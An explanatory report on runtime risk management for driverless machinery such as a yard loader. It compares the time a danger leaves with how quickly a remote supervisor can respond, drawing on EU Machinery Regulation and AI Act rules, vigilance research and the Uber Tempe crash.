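# Runtime risk management for highly automated machinery when a human supervisor cannot intervene in time

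## What highly automated machinery is and what its supervisor does

In highly automated machinery, the control system selects the machine's actions during work without continuous human control. Examples include driverless trucks in warehouses and mines, some industrial robots, and farm and construction machines that now work with an empty cab. A human supervisor usually remains responsible for the machine. The supervisor often sits in a control room, receives camera images and alerts, and steps in when something goes wrong.

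A heavy machine can injure someone within seconds, and a supervisor looking at another screen may react too late. Engineers can therefore add a runtime layer that monitors risk during operation and limits, stops or redirects the machine. This layer is separate from the software that performs the machine's task.

### What counts as machinery

European law defines machinery broadly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers almost any assembly of linked parts that has a drive system other than direct human or animal effort, at least one moving part and a specific application. Robot arms, warehouse trucks and excavators all meet this definition. An assembly that lacks only its application software also counts. Several machines that work towards the same end under common control can count as one machine, so a manufacturer may have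 to treat a fleet of driverless trucks as a single product and assess the risks that arise between the trucks.

Road vehicles, farm tractors, aircraft and seagoing ships mostly fall under other laws, although a machine mounted on a lorry or a tractor stays within the Regulation. The Regulation therefore covers a driverless loader in a quarry but not a self-driving car. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive of 2006.

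Workplaces with heavy machines were dangerous before the machines were automated. De Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, a summary of her doctoral research at Tampere University in Finland, reports about 3,286 fatal and 2.97 million non-fatal accidents at work in the European Union in 2022. Those totals include accidents of every kind, so they give no rate for automated machines. She also reports that loss of control of a machine, such as an unexpected start, is often the recorded cause. She describes a growing concern that accident patterns from mobile robots and automated cars could carry over to off-road machines, although many people expect automation to reduce accidents.

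### What "highly automated" means

An automatic press repeats the same stroke, whereas a driverless loader has to find a way around a lorry that was not there an hour ago. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) distinguish two properties often merged under the word "autonomy", though a machine can have much of one and little of the other. One is behaviour that fits the current situation, which requires some estimate of its risks. The other is self-sufficiency, the ability to keep working without human control even when a sensor fails or a component degrades.

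The best-known scale of automation is the car industry's standard SAE J3016, which grades driving systems. At levels 1 and 2 the driver must supervise the system constantly. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the system requests it, and at levels 4 and 5 the driver has no such duty. Schneider and colleagues point to doubts about level 3, because a driver may need longer to understand the situation again than the sensors can look ahead. The same difficulty arises in a quarry or a warehouse. European machinery law has no comparable levels for mobile machines. It has only the category of autonomous mobile machinery, which covers mobile machines with a mode in which the essential safety functions work without permanent interaction of an operator.

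### The example loader

To make the calculations easier to follow, this report uses an invented machine called the example loader. It is a driverless loader that moves material around an industrial yard where people also walk. Its supervisor sits in an office and receives its alerts and camera pictures, but does not watch it continuously. The loader's figures are round numbers assumed for the calculations.

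| Quantity | Assumed value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 12 t | the moving machine |
| Travel speed | 4 m/s | about 14 km/h |
| Braking on dry ground | 2 m/s² | speed falls by 2 m/s every second |
| Braking on wet ground | 1 m/s² | half the dry value |
| Response time | 0.5 s | from the moment a danger becomes detectable until the brakes act |
| Detection range | 15 m | greatest distance at which the sensors detect a person |
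| Walking speed | 1.6 m/s | speed of a person on foot |
| Margin | 1 m | spare distance to absorb errors |

### Hazard, danger zone, exposed person and risk

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines four ordinary words that safety engineers use in a strict sense. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. Dassa (2026) observes in *Standards and Safety*, an introduction for engineers at the particle physics laboratory CERN, that a hazard usually comes from stored energy, such as the pressure in a vessel, the height of a lifted load or the motion of a machine. At 4 m/s, the example loader has 96 kilojoules of kinetic energy (half of 12,000 kg times 4 squared), roughly enough to lift the machine 80 cm.

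The danger zone is any area in or around the machine where a person's health or safety is at risk. Around a fixed press, the zone stays in place and can be fenced off. The loader's danger zone moves with it and extends further ahead on wet ground, where the braking distance doubles. An exposed person is anyone wholly or partly inside the danger zone. A worker behind a stockpile becomes exposed when he walks out in front of the bucket or when the loader turns the corner towards him.

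Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. The loader's hazard is the same at three in the morning, when the yard is empty, as at shift change, when thirty people cross it. The risk is very different, and it can change in the time it takes someone to step through a door. Runtime risk management depends on the risk changing while the hazard stays constant.

### The order in which a manufacturer must reduce risk

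The European Union obliges manufacturers to reduce risk in a fixed order:

1. Eliminate the hazard or, where that is impossible, minimise the risk through the design itself. A top speed of 2 m/s instead of 4 would cut the loader's kinetic energy to a quarter.
2. Take protective measures against what remains. These can be guards, meaning physical barriers, or protective devices, such as a scanner that triggers the brakes when a person comes near.
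3. Inform users of the risks that are still left, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

Dassa finds the same sequence in the European rules for pressure equipment, so it is general to European safety law rather than specific to robots. The order is binding, so a manufacturer that could fit a brake cannot print a warning in the manual instead.

A runtime layer is a protective measure and belongs to step 2, so it does not justify making a machine needlessly heavy or fast. Under the same rules, emergency stop devices must back up other safeguards and may not replace them. A manufacturer who counts on the supervisor to press stop for every remaining risk is therefore relying heavily on a backup.

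### Assessment at the desk and management in the yard

The manufacturer applies these steps after a risk assessment, which it carries out before the machine goes on sale. It determines the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates each risk, decides whether the risk needs reducing, reduces it if so, and repeats the process.

Dassa describes failure modes and effects analysis, a common way to quantify the estimate. The analyst scores each possible failure for severity, probability and detection, and multiplies the three scores. In an analysis for an accelerator component at CERN, the scores ran from 1 to 4, and engineers had to act if the product exceeded 8 or any single score reached 4. One failure, a ruptured bellows that could release helium into the tunnel, scored 4 for severity. That score fell to 2 once the plan was to size the safety device for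 that case. Dassa warns that such scores are partly subjective and can be compared only within one analysis.

This works well for a pressure vessel bolted to the floor, because next year's conditions will resemble this year's. For the example loader, the analyst has to enter a single probability that someone stands in its path, covering all hours and all weather. If the analyst cautiously assumes the worst case, with wet ground and people everywhere, the loader crawls even through an empty, dry yard. A less cautious assumption would leave people unprotected on the bad days. Schneider and colleagues trace the problem to unknowns that nobody can settle during development but become measurable in operation. For example, a sensor on the machine can measure whether the yard is wet on a given Tuesday, which the designer cannot know in advance.

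In runtime risk management, the machine repeatedly estimates the current risk and its own abilities, such as how well its brakes and sensors are working, and adapts its behaviour. Schneider and colleagues model the process on a careful human operator, who watches the situation, thinks ahead, knows what the equipment can do, and then plans and acts. They present it as a vision with some working components and say that much of the engineering is unfinished.

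Managing risk during operation cannot replace assessing it at design time, however. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation. Any runtime adjustment must therefore stay within limits that have already been justified.

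### The main controller and the runtime layer

The main controller carries out the machine's task. In the example loader, it plans the route, steers and fills the bucket. It may include components trained on data, because nobody can write every rule for recognising a person in a camera image.

The European Union defines a safety function as a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk which that measure addresses. De Koning gives the example of a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the machine stops immediately, and the response is always the same. KAN's *Safe machines* (2021), from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that automated machines often work without direct human action. Much of the protection then depends on the parts of the control system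 that execute safety functions.

Engineers have a practical reason to keep safety functions separate from the software that drives the machine. They have no method that gives strong evidence that a trained component will work as intended in every situation, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that other channels must be responsible for safety. A function that only compares a distance with a limit and applies the brakes is far easier to check than a program that navigates a yard.

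The simplest runtime layer consists only of such fixed safety functions. More ambitious designs add a part that evaluates the situation. De Koning proposes a "safety reasoning module" that would analyse risk in real time and decide what protection is needed, while conventional safety functions carry it out. In May 2025 she listed building the module and assessing its effectiveness as future work. Schneider and colleagues want a similar addition and hope that a machine with a better estimate of risk can work faster, because it no longer has to operate as if the worst case applied. They concede that parts of their scheme, especially those that predict risk with AI models, may not be as reliable as safety standards require, so simple safety functions have to remain as a backup.

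### The supervisor's jobs

A driver in a cab does a lot of safety work that isn't in the job description. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* imagines a forklift whose automatic emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver, who is already looking that way, slams on the brakes just in time. The example is hypothetical and the article uses it to argue for stricter law, but it fairly illustrates what is lost when no driver is on board.

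The supervisor of a driverless machine inherits the driver's jobs with less to go on. For the example loader they are:

- Noticing danger. A worker steps out from behind a stockpile. The supervisor can see this only if a camera covers the spot and the supervisor is looking at that picture, or if an alert arrives in time.
- Judging it. The worker may be walking away from the loader's path or into it, and the orange shape by the fence may be a person or a jacket on a post.
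- Stopping the machine, by a command that has to travel over a network before the brakes act.
- Handling the unexpected: a burst hose, a spilled load, a child who has climbed the fence. No designer lists all such events in advance.
- Authorising a restart once the area is clear and the cause of the stop is understood.

These jobs differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human whose contribution a process needs before it can continue from a human who can only correct a process that runs anyway. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If the loader stands still until the supervisor authorises a restart, the supervisor is a gate, and the operator loses some working time when the supervisor is inattentive. Stopping the loader works like a switch, because the loader keeps driving unless the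 supervisor acts, and inattention can kill someone.

Baum and Laux use emergency braking in an automated vehicle as the case where even the switch fails, because the event is over before a person can correct it. People can still influence the outcome beforehand, for instance by setting the distance at which braking begins, but the machine has to apply that setting at the right moment.

The law does not release the supervisor from responsibility, and de Koning expects supervisors to remain part of the safety argument for now, as the people who step in when the machine fails. So for each machine, someone has to decide which of these jobs a runtime layer can take over from the supervisor, and what evidence would be enough to trust it.

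## Working out whether a person can intervene in time

Whether a supervisor can stop a machine before it injures someone depends on how much time the danger leaves and how much time the supervisor needs. The time available follows from simple physics. The time needed varies from person to person and from hour to hour, and most of the research on it comes from studies of car drivers and laboratory watchkeeping. An engineer has to compare the two times separately for each danger, because the same supervisor may be far too slow to protect a worker who steps in front of the bucket but have ten minutes to respond to an oil leak.

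### The procedure

1. Find the moment when the danger becomes detectable. A worker behind a stockpile may have been walking towards the loader for ten seconds, but the clock starts only when a sensor or the supervisor could first see him.
2. List every delay between that moment and the moment the brakes act.
3. Add the delays to get the response time. For each one, take a value that covers slow people and bad days, because an average leaves out the cases that end in accidents.
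4. Calculate the time available, meaning how long the machine can carry on before it has to start braking.
5. Compare the two. If the response time is longer, the supervisor cannot prevent the accident, however conscientious he or she is.

The table applies step 2 to the example loader. The totals of 0.5 and 5 seconds and their breakdown into parts are assumptions.

| Delay | Automatic stop | Stop by the remote supervisor |
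|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the person and raise an alert | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Supervisor turns to the right picture | none | 1.8 s |
| Supervisor judges what it shows | none | 1.5 s |
| Supervisor gives the stop command | none | 0.8 s |
| Command crosses the radio link | none | 0.4 s |
| Brakes begin to act | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 5.0 s |

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways of checking whether people can oversee an AI system. An auditor can work through a checklist, asking for instance whether there is a stop button and whether the supervisor has been trained. Or researchers can have supervisors monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice faults and intervene. If researchers time these experiments, the manufacturer also learns how long supervisors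 take to intervene, which a checklist can't show. But experiments cost far more, and Langer and colleagues add that it is hard to say how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

### The distance a machine needs

For a moving machine it is easier to compare distances than times. Suppose the machine travels at speed v and a person walks straight towards it. The separation distance S, at which stopping must begin if contact is to be avoided, has four parts:

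- During the response time T the machine keeps its speed and covers vT.
- It then brakes at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the machine covers another v²/(2a).
- The person keeps walking at 1.6 m/s until the machine stands still, and covers 1.6(T + v/a).
- A margin C absorbs errors, such as a sensor that places the person too far away.

Together they give

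S = vT + v²/(2a) + 1.6(T + v/a) + C

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning light curtains and similar devices. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's basic formula as S = K·T + C, where T is the total stopping time and K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person or 2 m/s for a reaching hand. That formula suits a stationary machine such as a press. If the machine can also move towards the person, the two speeds add up, so the loader's formula has terms for both.

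*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same terms for a robot arm working beside a person and splits the margin into three parts: how far a hand can reach in before the sensors register it, the error in locating the person, and the error in locating the robot. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, moved formulas of this kind into a normative annex, which manufacturers must follow if they claim to meet the standard. A yard loader is not an industrial robot as the standard uses the term, so here the formula is supported by physics but has no legal weight.

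The result depends on the accuracy of the speeds and times used to calculate it. The robot-arm study assumed that people approach at 0.8 m/s, because the workspace was small. The humanoid-robot study used the longest stopping time measured, because it could not give a certified one for a walking robot, whose stop depends on its balance and where it is in its stride.

### The example loader on dry ground

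The loader travels at 4 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 2 seconds to stop once the brakes act.

| Part of the distance | Automatic stop, T = 0.5 s | Remote supervisor, T = 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Loader travels before the brakes act | 2.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Loader travels while braking | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Person walks | 4.0 m | 11.2 m |
| Margin | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Separation distance | 11.0 m | 36.2 m |

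The sensors detect a person at 15 m. An automatic stop needs 11 m, while a stop by the supervisor needs more than 30 m. The loader and the walker close the 15 m in 2.7 seconds, so they collide more than 2 seconds before the supervisor's command has any effect on the brakes.

Setting S to 15 m and solving for T gives the longest workable response time. The braking distance, the distance walked during braking and the margin total 8.2 m regardless of response time, which leaves 6.8 m. Each second of response time adds 5.6 m, so T can be at most 6.8 divided by 5.6, or about 1.2 seconds. Even if the supervisor were already looking at the right picture and needed no time to judge it, the other delays in the table would add up to 1.7 seconds.

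Changing the assumptions changes the time limit, but the supervisor still cannot intervene in time. If the person stands still, the loader has 2.5 seconds. If he runs towards it at 3 m/s, it has less than 0.6 seconds, which is barely enough even for the automatic stop. Wet ground shortens the time available and a lower travel speed lengthens it, so a designer can also use the formula to derive a speed limit.

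### How quickly people take back control

Five seconds may look like a harsh assumption. The closest human task that researchers have measured at length is taking over from a self-driving car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, typically a turn of the steering wheel or a press on the brake pedal beyond 10%. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which the mean times of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Another source, covering 1,143 takeovers involving four vehicle manufacturers, gave an average of 1.14 seconds.

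If the loader's supervisor took 1.14 seconds, about 0.07 seconds would remain for the sensors, the radio link and the brakes together. The drivers who averaged 1.14 seconds also sat behind the wheel with the road in front of them, unlike the loader's supervisor. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a fair number of drivers take much longer than the mean, and they warn against designing for the mean. In one experiment in their review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1.84, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average needed more than 6 seconds. In another experiment, young drivers with no other task took longer in traffic, needing 3.52 seconds on a busy road and 2.58 on a quiet one.

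Car researchers usually give drivers far more time than the loader can. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) uses a simulator in which the request to take over comes 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead, or nearly 200 m away at 100 km/h. *Highly automated driving*, another simulator study, allows 8 seconds. Researchers chose these times for their experiments, and the choice does not show that either is long enough.

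Alerting the supervisor earlier helps, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but worse again when they have far too much, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. A yard has the same problem. If the loader alerted the supervisor to everyone within 60 m, the supervisor would get an alert each time someone walked to the canteen.

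How quickly a person can intervene also depends on what they know when the alert arrives. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who understood the situation better were quicker to switch out of automated mode and look where they needed to. A supervisor who has just opened a camera picture of a yard he was not watching understands very little of the situation at first.

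### Whether anyone is watching

Takeover studies measure how people respond to an alert. If the loader's sensors miss a worker, the supervisor gets no alert and has to notice the worker unaided after perhaps three uneventful hours.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces laboratory research on this kind of watching to Norman Mackworth, who showed in 1948 that people detect fewer brief signals as a watch goes on, with a robust decline after the first half hour. Later experimenters found that people also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect, over watches of 40 to 50 minutes. So a tired watcher is more likely to miss the worker and slower to act after seeing him.

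The early experiments also tested remedies. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline Mackworth found, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early study, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing. An operating manual that tells the supervisor to stay alert is therefore a poor safeguard compared with scheduled breaks.

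Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop looking. With the loader, a more reluctant supervisor would decide late in the shift that the orange shape by the fence is just a jacket. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say its explanation remains an open problem after more than 75 years.

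Vigilance also declines outside the laboratory, but the laboratory numbers may not apply to a control room. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, reports that drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time in realistic settings, and that surveillance and military monitoring show similar declines. This answers the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decline is largely a product of laboratory experiments, which impose an artificial watch on people. However, some of the classic vigilance curves come from tests with about 30 signals an hour, while a yard supervisor may go for weeks without a real emergency. Air traffic control is a closer comparison, though controllers are much busier. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks among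 the known failures of attention in that work.

A supervisor who is looking can still go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. If the loader's display labels the orange shape as an object and not a person, the supervisor may accept the label and let the loader drive on. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with system design and working context as causes of the bias. Mackworth failed to improve people's performance by urging them, which is another reason to doubt that awareness is enough, although he was studying lapses of attention and not misplaced trust.

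### Several machines for each supervisor

Companies have a strong reason to give one supervisor several machines, since they often remove the driver to save labour. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of remotely controlling automated vehicles at road works while varying how many requests an operator had to handle. Requests went unattended for the shortest time when operators had one to handle and the longest when they had four, and missed requests followed a similar pattern. Operators also differed most from one another at four requests, so a company that tests its best operator would overestimate how well its operators perform in general.

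Operators neglected vehicles less when the interface had them plan a path for each vehicle than when they worked with trajectories. Good interface design can therefore let one person handle more machines, but neglect still grew with the number of vehicles. Each extra second of neglect adds 5.6 m to the distance a moving loader needs.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

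| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
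| about 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system lost track of the pedestrian's movement because it discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object. Even after it recognised the emergency, it was not going to brake hard, because Uber had limited automatic braking for fear of false alarms and had ruled out emergency braking that would only soften an unavoidable impact. Uber relied on the operator to brake in such cases, yet the system gave her no alert during the second in which it suppressed braking.

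According to the NTSB, an attentive operator could have seen the pedestrian when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, so safety depended on an operator who was already watching.

An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and the NTSB concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But even an attentive operator would have had little margin, because participants in the driving studies took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, and they had a request to prompt them.

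The NTSB attributed her long distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. By the time of the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Research the NTSB reviewed suggests that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and the investigators wrote that humans are "very poor at this task". For any supervised machine, each improvement to the main controller therefore gives the supervisor less reason to watch it.

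Uber had also removed other protections. It cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video that would have shown phone use. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference. Simulations by Volvo, the car's maker, suggested that this braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The British testing organisation Thatcham Research re-enacted the crash with a standard car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. A simple automatic function would probably have protected the pedestrian better than the operator did. Before it resumed testing, Uber switched the factory braking back on, returned to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

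### Dangers that people still catch

A supervisor who cannot intervene in time is still useful. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, accept that direct supervision fails because autonomous systems act faster than people can react. They also point out that a machine following preset rules needs human judgement once conditions go beyond those rules. For example, a supervisor who sees smoke from a neighbouring building or children gathering at a gap in the fence understands what may happen next, even if nobody programmed the loader to recognise the danger.

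Human supervisors handle slow dangers better than fast ones because they have more chances to notice them. Suppose the supervisor glances at the loader's picture every 30 seconds. The chance that a glance falls within the 1.2 seconds available to intervene for the worker at 15 m is 4%, and even then the supervisor would react too late. An oil leak that takes ten minutes to become dangerous allows twenty glances, so missing several does no harm.

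The argument is weaker for dangers that are both new and fast, such as a load that slides off a passing lorry into the loader's path. The supervisor may understand at once what is happening but have no time to act. Simple automatic protection may also fail if its designers did not foresee the event. The manufacturer then has to rely on measures that do not depend on recognising the danger, such as lower speed, less mass and fewer people in the yard.

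### Three verdicts

For each danger, the comparison leads to one of three verdicts.

Human intervention is a sufficient safeguard if a slow but realistic response fits comfortably within the time available and the supervisor does not have to rely on vigilance to notice the danger. For example, an alarm might sound, or the machine might stand still until the supervisor answers.

A supervisor adds protection only if they happen to be watching and have enough time to intervene. The company should still give them a good camera view and a stop button. But the automatic protection has to be adequate without the supervisor, under the rule that an emergency stop is a backup.

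If the danger leaves less time than even a fast response takes, the design cannot rely on the person to intervene, and the manufacturer has to remove the danger or give that task to a runtime layer.

| Danger in the loader's yard | Time available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Slow leak of hydraulic oil, with a level alarm | Several minutes | The person suffices |
| Restart after a stop | No limit, because the loader stands still | The person suffices |
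| Visitor walking towards the loader, visible on a yard camera at 60 m | About 9 s | The person adds protection |
| Worker stepping out 15 m ahead | 1.2 s | The design cannot count on the person |

The assumed 5-second response would keep the visitor safe, but no alarm sounds at 60 m, so it depends on the supervisor watching the yard camera at the right moment. Adding an alarm there may improve the verdict if false alarms stay rare. If the company gives the same supervisor three more loaders, even the verdict on the oil leak will need rechecking.

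## What EU law asks of the supervisor and of the machine

The manufacturer needs to know whether European law accepts an automatic stop in place of a human one when a danger leaves the supervisor too little time to intervene. Most of the answer is in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which contains the mandatory design rules, called essential health and safety requirements. Chapter 1 of the annex covers all machinery, and chapter 3 adds rules for machines that move. The example loader has to meet both. Chapter 3 does not apply to a robot arm bolted to the floor, so the arm needs no supervisory function.

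The AI Act also has rules on human oversight. In July 2026 the EU changed how these rules apply to machinery, so a manufacturer's duties depend on when it puts the machine on the market.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Most of the AI Act ceases to cover machinery directly |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including Annex III, replaces the Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date by which new AI requirements in Annex III must apply |

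The EU also publishes consolidated texts, which merge a law with its amendments. The version of the Machinery Regulation dated 29 May 2026 incorporates only one amending act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2748, which deals with emergencies in the internal market and did not change the rules on supervisors and autonomous machines. Anyone who relies on this version alone will miss the changes of July 2026.

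### Drivers and supervisors

Under the Regulation, a driver is an operator responsible for moving a machine, who may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. A supervisor is a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Someone in the office who steers the loader with a joystick is a driver, and the loader must then stop automatically if, for example, the driver loses control or a validation signal fails to arrive within a set time. If the loader steers itself, someone in the office who only receives alerts and gives a few orders is a supervisor.

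EU law defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts limited orders. The EU therefore does not expect the supervisor to watch the machine all the time. Likewise, a loader that was safe only while someone watched it would not meet the definition of autonomous mobile machinery, even if its manufacturer had provided a remote supervision station.

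### What the supervisor must be able to see and do

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out what the supervisory function has to provide:

- a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working, moving and positioning itself in its area
- alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, in which the supervisor has to intervene
- remote orders to stop or start the machine or to move it to a safe position and safe state, and no other orders
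- a block on those orders unless the supervisor can see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working.

If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Read literally, the block also covers the stop order, so a supervisor whose camera picture had frozen could not stop the loader. The manufacturer can avoid this danger by designing the loader to stop itself whenever the camera picture or a protective device fails. Other parts of the annex support this solution, because they require protective devices to either remain fully effective or trigger a stop.

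A second difficulty is that the supervisory function is mandatory only "where relevant", and the Regulation does not explain when that is. The maker of a small driverless truck in a locked warehouse might argue that nobody needs to supervise it, but that argument would be hard to make for a 12-tonne loader working among pedestrians.

The Regulation also allows the machine to operate only while its supervisory function is active, but it does not make operation conditional on the supervisor being attentive. It sets no maximum response time and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor. A workstation switched on in an empty office might meet the requirement for an active function, but it would hardly meet the duty to alert the supervisor, because nobody would be there to receive the alert.

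A manufacturer could list the worker stepping out 15 m ahead of the loader as a situation that requires the supervisor's intervention, but the alert would come too late to help.

### What the machine must do by itself

The control system of autonomous mobile machinery must perform the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders. If the supervisor tells a loader to start without noticing a mechanic crouching by a wheel, the loader's own detection must still prevent the movement.

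Section 3.3.3 requires the manufacturer to protect people from a travelling autonomous machine in one or both of two ways, depending on its risk assessment. The manufacturer can enclose the working zone with guards or protective devices, or fit the machine with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A mine can often close off a haul road, but people cross the example yard all day, so the loader there needs detection devices.

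The Regulation requires braking that ensures safety under all the load, speed, ground and slope conditions that the manufacturer allows, but it sets no detection range in metres. On wet ground the loader needs 8 m to brake instead of 4, and a person can walk 7.2 m before the loader stops. Adding the 2 m that the loader travels during the response time and the 1 m margin gives a separation distance of 18.2 m, but the sensors reach only 15 m. The manufacturer therefore cannot allow the loader to drive at 4 m/s on wet ground among people. It has to lower the speed, extend the detection range or keep people out.

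Section 1.2.1 adds general rules for control systems. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic, failed wireless connections and reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations.

The rule on human errors matters most for the supervisor. Because vigilance is known to decline, a missed danger is a foreseeable error, and a design that injures someone whenever the supervisor misses a danger is difficult to reconcile with section 1.2.1. Manufacturers must also design for foreseeable misuse, which includes predictable human behaviour that departs from the instructions. Their argument would therefore be weak if they claimed that inattention falls outside the rule because it breaches the supervisor's instructions.

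Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The Regulation does not specify who must correct them or how quickly.

### Long watches and emergency stops

Annex III also contains ergonomic principles for reducing operators' fatigue and stress. One of them, in section 1.1.6(e), is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. It protects the person watching, and only indirectly the worker in the yard. The definition of an operator does not mention supervisors, but it includes anyone operating a machine, which describes someone who starts and stops a loader from an office fairly well. If such a supervisor is an operator, a manufacturer that relies on three hours of unbroken watching has a legal problem as well as a practical one.

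Section 1.2.4.3 requires an emergency stop unless one would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. The stop must work in every operating mode and is only a backup to other safeguards.

Section 3.3.3 excludes the travelling function from all of section 1.2.4, including the emergency stop rules, so the backup rule covers the loader's bucket and lifting arms but not its driving. For collisions with a moving loader, the manufacturer must follow the travel rules, which require the control system to perform the safety functions itself and the machine to have an enclosed zone, detection devices or both. Under these rules too, the supervisor's stop button cannot be the main protection for a pedestrian.

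### Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements (paragraph 2). It must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the company that uses it, or do both (paragraph 3). Paragraph 5 concerns biometric identification and is not relevant to machinery.

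The fourth paragraph lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Annex III already contains partial counterparts to most items on the list.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Closest existing rule in Annex III |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The supervisor's view of the machine and alerts |
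| Stay aware of automation bias | None |
| Interpret the output correctly | Where relevant, self-evolving machines communicate their planned actions comprehensibly |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Remote orders to stop or move to a safe position |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Remote stop and, except for travel, the emergency stop |

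The ability to override the output creates a problem when a runtime layer uses AI to detect people, because that output may be a command to brake. A supervisor who could override the command could drive the loader into a person whom the layer had detected correctly. Annex III prevents this by requiring the control system to perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. Any rule that extends Article 14 to machinery will have to distinguish between overriding the main controller, which usually makes the loader safer, and overriding the runtime layer's protection.

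Article 14 gives no response time either. A critic of automatic protection can argue that oversight is not effective if the supervisor always stops the machine too late. We return to this argument below, when we test whether the law still requires a person.

### How the AI Act stopped covering machinery directly

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. Section B lists laws on products such as cars and aircraft. Little of the Act applies directly to these products, and the AI requirements have to be brought in through the product laws.

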